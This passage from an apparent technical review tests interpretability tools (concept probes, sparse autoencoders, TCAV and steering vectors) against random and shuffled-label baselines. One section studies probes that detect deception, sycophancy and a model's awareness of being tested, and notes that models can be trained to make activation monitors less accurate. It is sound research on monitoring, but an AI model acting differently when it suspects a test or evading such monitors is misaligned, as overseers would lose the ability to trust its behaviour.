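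If we switch off $B$ and keep $A$, the output still equals $X$ every time. The same happens if we keep only $B$, or both. These three explanations therefore have zero risk, and more data of this kind will never separate them. Preferring the smallest explanation doesn't help either, because "$A$ alone" and "$B$ alone" are equally small. We can separate them with a new experiment that sets $A$ to 1 while $X$ is 0. The network then outputs 1, but "$B$ alone" predicts 0, so we can eliminate it. The same experiment on $B$ eliminates "$A$ alone", which leaves only "both".

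Identifiability therefore depends on which experiments we run, as well as on the network. Until someone runs the extra experiments, we can only say that either unit is sufficient. Identification is harder in real networks because nobody knows in advance which interventions would distinguish the candidates. Even in small networks, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) used exhaustive searches and found several incompatible explanations of the same behavior.

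Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, apply the idea to steering. Let $h(x)$ be the activation for prompt $x$ and $F$ the rest of the network. Two steering vectors $v$ and $v'$ are observationally equivalent if

$$F\big(h(x)+\alpha v\big)=F\big(h(x)+\alpha v'\big)\quad\text{for every prompt }x\text{ and strength }\alpha.$$

A steering vector is identifiable if every vector equivalent to it points in the same direction. Length doesn't matter because changing $\alpha$ can compensate for it.

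### Would better methods be enough?

In December 2025, Méloux and colleagues called non-identifiability the common root of the failures they had collected. In their November 2026 revision, they attribute many of the failures to it, alongside the other three errors. The revised wording fits the history of saliency maps better. Guided backpropagation produces exactly one map for each network, image and class, so the map itself isn't ambiguous. We could also call it non-identifiability when that map doesn't single out an answer to the reader's question, but the term would then cover almost every wrong explanation and no longer suggest a remedy.

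Some saliency failures had simple fixes, such as keeping the signs of the scores or using the difference between two logits. This supports the rival view that bad explanations come from bad methods, which better ones will replace. In 2020, Leavitt and Morcos saw real progress toward robust saliency methods, but also noted that some maps designed to fix problems with earlier ones had significant limitations of their own.

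Researchers have already had this argument about activations. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) describe an experiment in which Makelov and colleagues changed activations along a direction that seemed to carry a feature. The model's behavior changed as expected, but it changed in the same way when they activated a perpendicular direction. Makelov and colleagues warned of an "interpretability illusion". *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) attributes the illusions to how they trained and evaluated the method, and argues that their definition of an illusion would also rule out explanations they consider sound.

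Both sides could be right about different errors. Better methods can reduce estimation error and misspecification, but in the two-unit example no improvement in the analysis would help without the extra interventions. Lin and Liu argue that researchers often overlook this. Of ten interpretability papers they examined, none had a section on the assumptions needed to identify a mechanism, and eight relied fully or partly on a performance measure instead. They chose the papers by hand, so we can't tell from the count how common these practices are.

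### What carries over to activations

Untrained networks preserve a lot of information about their inputs, so we should expect probes to work on them to some extent. For example, a word's embedding remains part of the residual stream even if the layers are random. How well a probe does should depend on whether the test words also appeared in its training data. With random embeddings, "incredible" is no closer to "wonderful" than to "horrible", so a probe trained on some adjectives should do no better than chance on new ones. But film reviews share many words, and a probe can learn each of them separately. This may be why Méloux and colleagues could not statistically distinguish sentiment probes on BERT from probes on randomized copies.

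A probe is also trained on labels, which most saliency maps don't have. A researcher can shuffle the labels and retrain the probe. If it learns the shuffled labels about as well as the real ones, its accuracy is better evidence of the probe's flexibility than of a concept in the activations.

A sparse autoencoder learns from activations, and these reflect the text as well as the weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, give a simple argument for why readable latents might survive randomization. Suppose an input is a sum of a few directions, $x=Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and most entries of $z$ are zero. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$, trained or random, gives

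$$Wx=(WD)z.$$

The directions have changed, but the sparse list $z$ is the same. Language is plausibly sparse in this sense, so an untrained layer could pass that structure on to the autoencoder, although nonlinear layers complicate the argument. Heap and colleagues point out that such latents might still faithfully describe the simple computation a random network performs. The problem would then be that a user mistakes structure in the text for something the model learned. A latent's effect on the output is better evidence about the model, because a standard sparse autoencoder is trained without using the later layers.

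Unlike saliency maps, steering vectors pass the model randomization test automatically. The altered activation $h+\alpha v$ goes through the rest of the network, so its effect has to depend on the weights. For example, no vector could make an untrained model write a hostile review, because an untrained model can't write a review at all. Passing the test is therefore not evidence that a steering vector represents the concept it is named after.

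The matching failure is a lack of specificity: any comparable push would have changed the behavior about as much. What counts as comparable is partly a choice. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) uses three nulls. A random vector of the same length controls for the size of the push. A vector built from the same examples with shuffled labels controls for the examples and the method of building the vector. The strictest null is a vector that changes the output on unrelated prompts as much as the steering vector does, which controls for general disruption.

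*SteerCheck* (2026) also builds nulls from the original prompt pairs. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two activations in pair $i$, one family of nulls is

$$v_{\text{null}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n s_i d_i,$$

where each sign $s_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random. Such a vector can retain part of the original. If 60 of 100 pairs happen to keep their sign, the average sign is 0.2, so the null includes about a fifth of the original vector. Some of its effect may then come from the concept itself.

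Manipulating a probe's reading may be easier than manipulating a gradient map. Let $r(x)$ be the reading and $S(x)$ the output. Changing the gradient map while the output stays put requires curvature, but changing the reading does not. A small step of length $s$ perpendicular to $\nabla S$ can change the reading by up to about

$$s\,\|\nabla r\|\sin\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $\nabla r$ and $\nabla S$. An attacker runs out of room only if the two gradients are parallel, which means that the reading and the output respond to small changes in the same way. The same holds for the value of an active latent. Text offers some protection, because an attacker who can't alter the embeddings directly has to swap or add whole words.

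A reading can change and still be correct, because the model may represent a review as less positive than before while predicting the same next word. Manipulability recurs only if the reading changes while the model's representation of the concept does not. For steering vectors and sparse autoencoders, manipulability can also take the form of non-identifiability. A different vector may steer the model equally well, or a second training run may produce a different dictionary.

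The counterpart of input-insensitivity is a probe that reads a concept the model doesn't use. This seems likely to happen, because a probe's training never involves the model's output. The natural test is to remove the probe's direction from the activations and see whether the output changes. Removal can produce activations unlike any the model normally computes, much as gray holes produced unfamiliar photographs, so the effect should be compared with that of removing a random direction. An unchanged output doesn't prove that the concept is unused. In the two-unit example, removing $A$ changes nothing because $B$ does the same job.

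A steering vector is the same for every prompt, so its average effect may hide prompts on which it does nothing or has the opposite effect.

The table lists the predictions. The auto-interpretability score in the table measures how well a language model can predict where a latent is active from a written description of that latent.

| Tool | Predicted failure | Comparison | The failure recurs if |
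|---|---|---|---|
| Concept probe | Model-independent | Probes on untrained networks | They are about as accurate as probes on the trained network |
| Concept probe | Fits arbitrary labels | Probes trained on shuffled labels | They learn the shuffled labels about as well as the real ones |
| Concept probe | Manipulable | Slightly altered inputs or weights with nearly the same output | The reading flips although the concept hasn't changed |
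| Concept probe | Input-insensitive | Removing the probe's direction or a random one | The output changes no more than with the random direction |
| Steering vector | Not specific (replaces model-independence) | Random or shuffled-label vectors of matched strength | They change the behavior about as much |
| Steering vector | Manipulable | Vectors that point in clearly different directions | They have the same effect on behavior |
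| Steering vector | Input-insensitive | Effects on individual prompts | Many prompts show no effect or the opposite one |
| Sparse autoencoder | Model-independent | Latents from untrained networks | Their auto-interpretability scores are about as high |
| Sparse autoencoder | Manipulable | Slightly altered inputs, or a second training run | Different named latents appear although the output or the reconstruction quality stays the same |
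| Sparse autoencoder | Input-insensitive | Removing a named latent or another active one | Outputs related to the name change no more than with the other latent |

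## Do concept probes measure the model, the data or the probe?

A probe can be accurate because the model learned the concept, because the label can be recovered from the text even after almost any processing, or because the probe learned the task from its own labeled examples. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish these explanations. Researchers have therefore compared probes on trained networks with probes on untrained ones, and probes for real labels with probes for made-up ones.

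### Probing networks that have learned nothing

*What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) introduced ten tasks for testing sentence encoders, which are networks that turn a sentence into a single vector. Some of the encoders had random weights apart from their pretrained word embeddings. One of these was a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that processes a sentence in both directions. A probe on its vectors told past from present tense with 89.2 percent accuracy when the LSTM's weights were random, and 89.5 percent when they had been trained for translating English into French. When the probe had to name which of 1,000 words a sentence contained, its accuracy was 88.8 percent with the untrained encoder and only 58.3 percent with the trained one.

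The probe couldn't have memorized the verbs, because no main-verb form appeared in both the training and the test sentences. But in 95.2 percent of the test sentences, the tense of the main verb was also the most common tense in the sentence, so the probe could usually get the answer from the other verbs. Averaging the pretrained embeddings, without an encoder, gave 89.1 percent accuracy. On this task the accuracy seems to come almost entirely from the data and the embeddings. Training the encoder mattered more for telling whether the object of a sentence was singular or plural, where the translation encoder reached 89.1 percent and the untrained one 81.9 percent.

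The embeddings don't explain everything an untrained encoder can do. In one task, Conneau and colleagues replaced a noun or verb in half the sentences and trained a probe to detect the altered ones. The probe's accuracy was 54.2 percent on averaged embeddings, close to chance, and 73.3 percent on an untrained LSTM. Training the LSTM to translate didn't improve the result. Some of what a probe finds may therefore come from the architecture, much as a random convolutional network preserves the edges in a photograph.

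Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, found that the amount of labeled data also affects probe results. They tested an untrained LSTM on naming each word's part of speech and on a harder task with 1,327 grammatical categories. With all roughly 50,000 labeled sentences, it came within 3 percentage points of the best trained model on the first task and within 8 on the second. With 1 percent of the sentences, it did worse than a lookup table that gives each word its most common tag, while the best trained model's scores fell by only 2 and 9 points.

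Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probes were memorizing combinations of neighboring words. To check, they trained probes to identify a neighboring word from an activation, and probes on the untrained network beat those on every trained one. An untrained network keeps a fairly complete record of its input words, and a probe with enough examples can learn the grammar from that record. *No Training Required* (2019) later recommended random encoders as a baseline for sentence classification.

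### The film reviews and the randomized BERT

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the same idea to sentiment. Méloux and colleagues ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through a BERT model with random weights and averaged the activations over each sentence. They then tested whether the main directions of variation in each layer correlated with sentiment. Many did, at p < 0.05. The team had deliberately not corrected for the number of tests, and didn't expect the correlations to survive a correction. But a simple probe also classified held-out sentences better than chance, and the missing correction doesn't explain that.

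Averaging makes the reason easy to see. If we ignore the layers and let $e(x_t)$ be the random embedding of word $x_t$, the probe's reading for a sentence of $n$ words is

$$w\cdot\bar h=\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}w\cdot e(x_t).$$

Each word contributes its own score, $w\cdot e(x_t)$, so training the probe effectively builds a list of positive and negative words, which works on any new review that contains them. The activations do contain information about sentiment, but the model didn't compute it.

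Computing their p-value amounts to ranking the trained network's probe among probes on randomized copies of the network. With 20 copies there are 21 places, so if training made no difference, the trained network's probe would rank first by chance one time in 21. First place is the most extreme result possible, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/21. Their experiments used 100 copies, which lowers the limit to 1/101, or about 0.01.

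On 1,000 film-review sentences, probes on pretrained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but this test could not distinguish them from probes on randomized BERT at any layer. At a threshold of 0.05, this would mean at least 5 of the 100 random networks did as well as the trained one. The gap did widen in the later layers.

BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. Activations in this version of BERT have 768 numbers, and each round of cross-validation left 900 sentences for training, so the probe had almost as many weights as examples. Unless its training discouraged large weights, the probe probably fitted a lot of noise, which could hide a real difference between the networks.

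The other two experiments favored the trained models. For parts of speech, BERT's middle layers beat the randomized copies, though by much less than they beat always guessing the most common tag. For geography, the researchers trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using the small language model Pythia-160m. For the randomized versions, they kept the trained embeddings and randomized only the layers above. The embeddings alone explained about 45 percent of the variation in location. This fell to about 38 percent after the random layers and rose slightly after the trained ones. By the final layers, the difference between the trained and random networks was about 25 times the spread among the random networks.

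The prediction that probe results would not depend on the model held for sentiment in BERT, partly for parts of speech, and not for geography in the last layers. Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the trained network's advantage over a random one. This seems right, provided the researcher says which trained parts the random network keeps. Keeping the trained embeddings isolates what the layers add, while randomizing everything tests the whole model.

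### How much can the probe learn by itself?

A linear probe with $d$ weights and a bias can fit any labels on up to $d+1$ examples, as long as the examples are in general position, meaning that none lies on the line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent through the others. Tigges and colleagues trained their sentiment probes on 55 adjectives. GPT-2 small has activations of 768 numbers, so the probe could have learned any assignment of "positive" and "negative" to those words. Only its accuracy on the 30 held-out adjectives is evidence about the model.

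Holding out words is not always practical, since realistic text repeats most of its words. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) instead proposed measuring the probe's capacity to memorize. A control task has the same inputs and set of labels as the real task, but the researcher assigns each word in the vocabulary a random label and uses it wherever that word occurs. With 45 part-of-speech tags, for example, "incredible" might get the label for past-tense verbs in every sentence. The labels follow no rule, so a probe can do well only by identifying each word and remembering its label.

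They defined selectivity as

$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

Hewitt and Liang tested this on ELMo, a recurrent language model with two layers on top of its word embeddings. The table gives percentages for part-of-speech tagging. A "nonlinear" probe here has one hidden layer of 1,000 units.

| Activations | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
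|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 1 | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | Nonlinear | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained LSTM on ELMo's embeddings | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The two probes on layer 1 are almost equally accurate, but the nonlinear one also learned nearly all of the random labels. Its accuracy is therefore poor evidence that ELMo organizes words by part of speech. Making its hidden layer much smaller raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points. The usual way of restraining probes was dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. It didn't reliably improve selectivity. When the task was to find the word that each word grammatically depends on, the nonlinear probe was slightly more accurate on the random version (93.0 percent) than on the real one (92.3 percent).

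Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. Layer 1 looks better than layer 2 by accuracy, and layer 2 looks barely better than an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on layer 1 and on the untrained network rely on word identity, which is easier to decode there, whereas layer 2 encodes something closer to the part of speech itself.

In the last row of the table, the untrained LSTM has a selectivity of 20.6, far above that of the nonlinear probe on real ELMo activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, presents control tasks as the baseline for probes and takes high selectivity to mean that the representation encodes the property. The untrained LSTM may encode the property too, since it inherits trained embeddings, but that wouldn't show that the layer under study learned anything. Researchers therefore need to test the model by randomizing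 its weights, as well as testing the probe by shuffling labels.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agree that probes need controls but object to how control tasks are built. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but a control task gives it the same label everywhere. The ideal model for such a task only memorizes each word's label and predicts the most frequent label for words it wasn't trained on, so the control is a different kind of problem from the one it is supposed to calibrate.

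*Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a method that gets its answers by prompting the language model instead of training a separate classifier. The method scored 74.48 percent on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task, which made it the least selective method in the comparison. The paper's other tests had pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper's explanation is that a control task measures the probe alone only if the representation plays no part in solving it. But a language model does represent which word it is processing, so some of the control accuracy comes from the model.

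*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. The count includes the bits needed to describe the probe, so a probe that memorizes the labels needs a longer message than one that finds a simple rule. This measure captures the effect Zhang and Bowman saw when they cut the training data. It worked without the tuning that selectivity requires, even with a nonlinear probe known to have low selectivity.

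Researchers can also adapt the control to whatever the probe might be memorizing. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will lead to the right answer when patched into another run. Activations from early positions in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position.

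The paper measures performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5. All 50 probes beat the position control, by an average of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so they evidently do more than read off the position.

### Encoded but not used

Even if a probe passes all of these tests, the model might not use what the probe reads. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this by training networks on a task for which the probed property was useless. The task was natural language inference, in which a network decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. From a large dataset, they kept only the pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense was the same in every example and couldn't help the network decide.

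A probe recovered tense almost as accurately from an LSTM encoder trained only on past-tense sentence pairs (82.79 percent) as from one trained on an equally large sample with mixed tenses (82.93 percent). The results for the grammatical number of the subject and of the object were similar.

Pretrained embeddings supplied much of this information. In a separate comparison on the full task, random starting embeddings lowered the same encoder's accuracy on tense from 82.48 to 61.4 percent. But even with random starting embeddings, networks whose task did not require tense encoded it better than chance and about as well as networks trained on mixed tenses.

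Ravichander and colleagues then ran a test without natural language. A network had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, *a* or *b*. They inserted the letter *c* at random into half of the strings, which did not affect the answer. A probe could still detect the *c* well above chance. Encoders with fewer units retained less information about the *c*, which suggests that a network with spare capacity carries irrelevant information. We would expect this failure from input-insensitivity, and it is probably the best-established problem with probes.

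Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, test for use directly by erasing the property and watching what the model does. If $w$ is the probe's direction, scaled to length one, the new activation is

$$h'=h-(w\cdot h)\,w.$$

"Amnesic Probing" tests whether BERT uses the information a linear probe finds. It removes the probe's direction from BERT's activations, so the probe outputs zero for every input. Other directions may still carry the property, so the paper trains a new probe on what is left and removes its direction too, repeating this until no linear probe beats guessing. BERT then predicts words from the altered activations. As a control, the paper removes the same number of random directions. It found that high probe accuracy doesn't mean the model uses the information to predict words, and it revised earlier claims about what different layers of BERT contribute.

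This goes further than accuracy, but it assumes that the probe's direction is the concept's direction. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar et al., 2022) found that even under the conditions most favorable to learning the concept alone, the probe still put weight on other features. A correlated feature helps a classifier separate its training examples, so training can give that feature weight too.

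Take an activation with two numbers, one for sentiment and one for the length of the review, and suppose that positive reviews tend to be longer. A probe might learn the direction $(0.8,\,0.6)$. Removing it from a review with sentiment 1 and length 0 gives

$$(1,0)-0.8\,(0.8,\,0.6)=(0.36,\,-0.48).$$

More than a third of the sentiment remains, and the review now looks short. A second round of removal would erase both numbers completely. If the model's output then changes, the cause may be the loss of sentiment or length. If the output doesn't change, that is better evidence that this model doesn't need the property, but another part of the network could be compensating, as with the two units that do the same job.

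### TCAV: a probe with a gradient

TCAV, the method that helped some participants spot a planted hospital tag or background, asks about use without erasing anything. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced it in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2018). The user supplies example pictures of a concept, such as stripes, along with a set of random pictures, and trains a linear probe to separate their activations at some layer. Call its direction $v$. For each picture $x$ of a zebra, let $h(x)$ be the activation and $f$ the rest of the network up to the zebra logit. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which a small step toward stripes would raise that logit:

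$$\mathrm{TCAV}=\frac{\#\{x:\nabla f(h(x))\cdot v>0\}}{\#\{x\}}.$$

An ordinary probe needs only the activations. Like a saliency map, TCAV also needs the gradient of the output, but it produces one number for a concept and a class instead of a score for every pixel.

Any direction gets a TCAV score, even a meaningless one. If only a linear layer remains above the probe, the gradient is the same for every picture, and every direction that isn't perpendicular to it scores exactly 0 or 1. A single score of 1 is therefore no evidence that the concept matters to the model. So Kim and colleagues train the probe many times, typically 500, each time against different random pictures, and accept the concept only if the average score differs significantly from 0.5. Users can also train probes to separate one random set of pictures from another, and compare the concept's scores with the scores from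 these random probes.

This test removes directions whose score came from one lucky set of pictures, but it doesn't show that the concept matters much. Suppose the stripes direction is nearly perpendicular to the gradient but always points slightly toward it. It scores 1 in every run and easily passes the test, although moving along it hardly changes the logit. More runs won't fix this, because the score uses only the sign of each change in the logit and ignores its size.

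TCAV has the same logit problem as saliency maps. Adding the same function to every logit can change the TCAV score without changing any prediction. Using the difference between two logits fixes this for both methods.

Brown and Kvinge showed in 2021 that concept scores can be manipulated in a way that saliency maps can't. They found that slight changes to the example pictures that define a concept could make stripes appear unimportant for recognizing zebras, or polka dots appear important. The network's use of stripes can't have changed, because they didn't alter the network or the zebra pictures. The new score is for a different direction that is still labeled "stripes". This meets the condition for manipulability that the comparison with saliency maps suggested, though the attacker needs access to the concept examples, which a user can guard.

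Concept scores also vary without an attacker. Méloux and colleagues list studies in which the explanations had high variance or changed a lot with the dataset that defined the concepts. One of these studies recommends reporting uncertainty along with the scores. Repeating a TCAV analysis with a second, independently collected set of stripe images would be sensible.

### Truth, deception and evaluation awareness

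Developers want to use probes to tell whether a model believes its answer, is deceiving its user, or has recognized that it is being tested. These concepts are much harder to isolate with labels than past tense is, and a probe that works on its training distribution may be detecting something that only correlates with the label there.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* that this happens with probes for correctness, social bias and safety. They propose that the probes instead measure how much probability the model assigns to an answer. A model tends to assign more probability to correct answers, so a probe trained on correct and incorrect answers could learn either correctness or probability.

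To separate correctness from probability, the researchers trained some probes on answer pairs in which the correct answer was much more probable, and others on pairs in which the wrong answer was much more probable. The label "correct" meant the same thing in both sets. On the same held-out questions, probes from the first set beat a baseline that picks the answer with the highest average log-probability per token, while probes from the second set fell below it. The result held in all twelve combinations of four models and three datasets.

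They also trained probes only on pairs of wrong answers, to rank the more probable answer in each pair higher. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science exam questions, the resulting probe for Qwen2.5-7B picked the correct answer 78.0 percent of the time, against 50.0 percent for the baseline. A probe can evidently look like a truth detector even if it was trained only on wrong answers.

In the selected training pairs, probability and correctness predicted the label equally well, so the probe could use whichever was easier to read, and the results show that this was probability. They don't rule out a separate direction for correctness, which a probe might find if the training pairs were balanced so that probability didn't predict the label. Still, the practical worry is serious, because a truth probe would be most useful when the model assigns high probability to a wrong answer, and a probe that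 follows probability fails in exactly those cases. Similarly, a steering vector meant to favor correct answers favored wrong ones when the model already assigned them higher probability.

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) ran an unusually varied set of nulls in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. They built probes to detect whether Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct is in a test or in real use. The probe they selected used the difference between activations for "yes" and "no" answers to questions about being tested. These are the results on one benchmark of test and deployment prompts.

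| Classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Evaluation-awareness probe | 0.816 |
| "Yes" minus "no", without the question about testing | 0.682 |
| Number of special characters | 0.598 |
| Prompt length | 0.584 |
| Random direction with matching statistics | 0.517 |

Comparing the selected probe only with a random direction would have made it look too good. The probe trained on bare "yes" and "no" answers already achieves more than half of the selected probe's advantage over guessing, even though its training examples never mention tests. Nguyen and colleagues built 480 probes, one for each combination of six training sets and 80 layers, and chose the best layer for each training set by its AUROC on this same benchmark. They didn't select the random directions this way. A fairer null would also take the best of 80 random directions, just as the salmon study needed a correction for the number of voxels.

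On new data, the probe classified as tests 100 percent of the prompts from an insider-trading scenario, 94.2 percent from a test of deliberate underperformance, and 80.6 percent from a role-playing set, but only 37 percent from a set about an AI that lies. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the model represents many safety evaluations as artificial. But they also noticed that prompts classified as tests often contained more structured or formatted text, and that the probe classified math questions from real users as tests. The probe may therefore be partly detecting exam-style formatting. Counting special characters or measuring length doesn't rule this out, because a probe can combine many such cues.

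Probes for deception have done better on new data. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on simple honest and dishonest statements and role-plays, then tested them on more realistic cases, including concealed insider trading. The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. At a threshold that gave false alarms on 1 percent of ordinary chats, the probe caught 95 to 99 percent of the deceptive responses. The researchers still considered this insufficient for a robust defense. One reason for caution is that concepts can overlap. In the evaluation-awareness study, conversations with deceptive actions tended to seem more like tests than honest ones did, so a probe for deception may respond partly to signs of a test, and vice versa. Models can also be trained to make monitors of their activations less accurate, so a probe's accuracy on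 one model may not carry over to the next.

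## Does a change in behavior show that a steering vector carries the named concept?

A probe can detect a concept that the model never uses. Steering goes further by showing that changing the activations changes the behavior, but a different vector might have changed it just as much. For example, a vector meant to make a model less sycophantic (less inclined to tell users what they want to hear) could simply make it disagree more, or disrupt it so badly that it loses most of its usual behaviors, including flattery. The evidence that a vector carries the named concept therefore depends heavily on which other vectors the researcher compares it with.

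### Why a random direction is easy to beat

Researchers usually compare the steering vector with a random direction of the same length. If the random direction changes the behavior less, they often call the steering vector specific to its concept.

The random-vector control compares the steering vector with directions nearly orthogonal to it. Let $u$ be the steering vector scaled to length one, and $r$ a random vector of length one in $d$ dimensions. Their cosine is the coordinate of $r$ along $u$. The squares of all $d$ coordinates add up to 1 and every coordinate has the same distribution, so the average square is $1/d$ and the cosine has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$. In the language model Qwen3-14B, an activation has 5,120 numbers, so the standard deviation is 0.014. Even among a few hundred random directions, the largest cosine should be only about 0.04.

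A steering vector can change behavior more than random directions do without being close to the named concept. For a small push, the change in a behavior score is roughly the dot product of the push with the score's gradient. *SteerCheck* (2026), which tests an anti-sycophancy vector in Qwen3-14B, measured a cosine of 0.154 between the vector and that gradient. This puts them 81 degrees apart, but 0.154 is still 11 standard deviations above the average for random directions. A vector that makes answers start with "No" might do as well. Beating random directions therefore shows that the vector isn't arbitrary, but not that it carries the concept it is named after.

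### Equal doses and three kinds of null

Vectors of equal length can also differ in strength, because later layers respond to some directions far more than to others. The researchers behind *SteerCheck* matched strength by the effect on unrelated text instead. They took neutral prompts and scaled each vector until steering shifted the model's predictions over the next 16 tokens by the same amount. Their measure of the shift was the KL divergence, which is zero for two identical probability distributions and grows as they separate. For a push of size $c$ along $v$, the divergence $\kappa$ and the change in the behavior score $s$ are approximately

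$$\kappa\approx\frac{c^2}{2}\,v^\top Fv,\qquad \Delta s\approx c\,(g\cdot v)=(g\cdot v)\sqrt{\frac{2\kappa}{v^\top Fv}}.$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of $s$, and the Fisher information matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to changes in each direction. With $\kappa$ held between 0.09 and 0.11, a vector can't outperform another just by disrupting the model more.

The researchers computed the steering vector as the average difference between paired activations, following Panickssery and colleagues. The score was the model's preference, in logits, for the non-sycophantic answer over the sycophantic one, averaged over 128 items. They compared the vector with 320 draws from each of three null families. Isotropic draws can point in any direction. PCA draws stay within the eight directions in which the activations vary most. Sign-randomized draws are the shuffled nulls described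 earlier, built from the original pairs with random signs.

With 100 draws per family, the lowest possible p-value after correcting for three tests would have been 3/101, or about 0.03, which is above the 0.01 threshold set in advance.

The steering vector raised the score by 4.23 on average.

| Null family | 95th percentile of effects | Draws above 4.23 | Adjusted p-value | Spread (SD) of cosine with the steering vector |
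|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0.014 |
| PCA | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0.338 |
| Sign-randomized | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 | 0.577 |

The test against sign-randomized vectors failed narrowly; it would still have passed with two draws above 4.23. Someone who ran only the random-direction control would have reported a specific effect.

### How shuffled labels rebuild the vector

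The last column of the table explains most of the failure. Suppose all $n$ pairs have exactly the same difference $d$. A sign-randomized vector is then

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i\,d=\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i\Big)d,$$

which is a multiple of $d$ whatever the signs are. With 100 pairs the multiple is typically about 0.1 or −0.1, so the shuffled vector is short. But matching the dose scales it back up, and it becomes either the original vector or its exact opposite. About half the shuffles would then tie with the original, and no steering vector could pass, however purely it carried its concept. Oddly, the null is hardest to beat when the pairs are most consistent.

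Real pairs also differ in ways that have nothing to do with the concept. Say each difference has a shared part of length 3 and a perpendicular part of length 4 that varies randomly from pair to pair. Shuffling shrinks both parts by a factor of roughly $\sqrt n$. After rescaling, the cosine with the original is typically around 3/5 or −3/5, and collecting more pairs doesn't reduce it. *SteerCheck* gives the general approximation

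$$\operatorname{sd}(\cos)\approx A=\frac{\operatorname{rms}_i(d_i\cdot u)}{\operatorname{rms}_i(\|d_i\|)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference in pair $i$ and rms is the root mean square. For the tested vector, $A$ was 0.606 and the measured spread was 0.577. In 21 other calculations, covering three sets of pairs at seven layers each in two related Qwen models, the spread was never below 0.44.

In the main test, a quarter of the sign-randomized draws had a cosine above 0.5 with the original vector. The four draws that outperformed the original had cosines of 0.80, 0.86, 0.87 and 0.93 with it, so they were near copies.

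Pooling all 960 null vectors shows how little of the original direction one needs:

| Average cosine with the steering vector | Average effect, as a share of 4.23 |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

The pooled families differ in more than their cosines, so this is not a controlled experiment. Still, a vector with a cosine of 0.30 produces almost three quarters of the effect. The curve is nearly flat where it would have to be steep for the behavior to single out one direction. The same problem arises in asking whether steering vectors are unique.

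Isotropic random vectors, whose cosine with the steering vector averages zero, raised the score by 1.12 on average. If reversing a vector simply reversed its effect, this average would be about zero, because a random vector and its opposite are equally likely. Some of the increase must therefore come from pushing the model in any direction at all, perhaps because mild disruption weakens its preference for agreeing. The steering vector itself shows little of this general effect. Its exact opposite lowered the score by 3.90, so nearly all of its effect reverses.

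### How much the failed test counts for

The researchers kept the negative verdict but limited what it means. Their p-value is valid if, apart from the concept, either member of a pair could equally well have been the positive one. Overlap between the shuffled vectors and the original doesn't break that assumption, but it does limit which alternatives the test can distinguish from the original. They therefore describe the result as a failure to establish specificity, not as evidence that specificity is absent. That seems right, because a vector's failure to outperform near copies of itself is weak evidence.

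The full test also required the vector to beat the nulls on its seventh-lowest effect among the 128 items, so that a good average couldn't hide harm to some of them. That effect was −1.5, and the vector failed against all three families of nulls, even the isotropic one. The researchers hadn't measured how often this part of the test would detect a real effect, so they don't read much into the failure. They did measure the sensitivity of the part about averages, by planting directions with a known cosine to the behavior's gradient. Using a somewhat different rule, the test detected a cosine of 0.20 but not 0.15. The real vector's cosine was 0.154.

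They ran positive controls, with 512 items and 999 draws per family, to check whether the whole test was possible to pass. A vector for continuing English text in French passed every part in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. French is a good choice because few unrelated vectors would happen to produce it. A vector for making text less toxic passed in DeepSeek but failed in Qwen.

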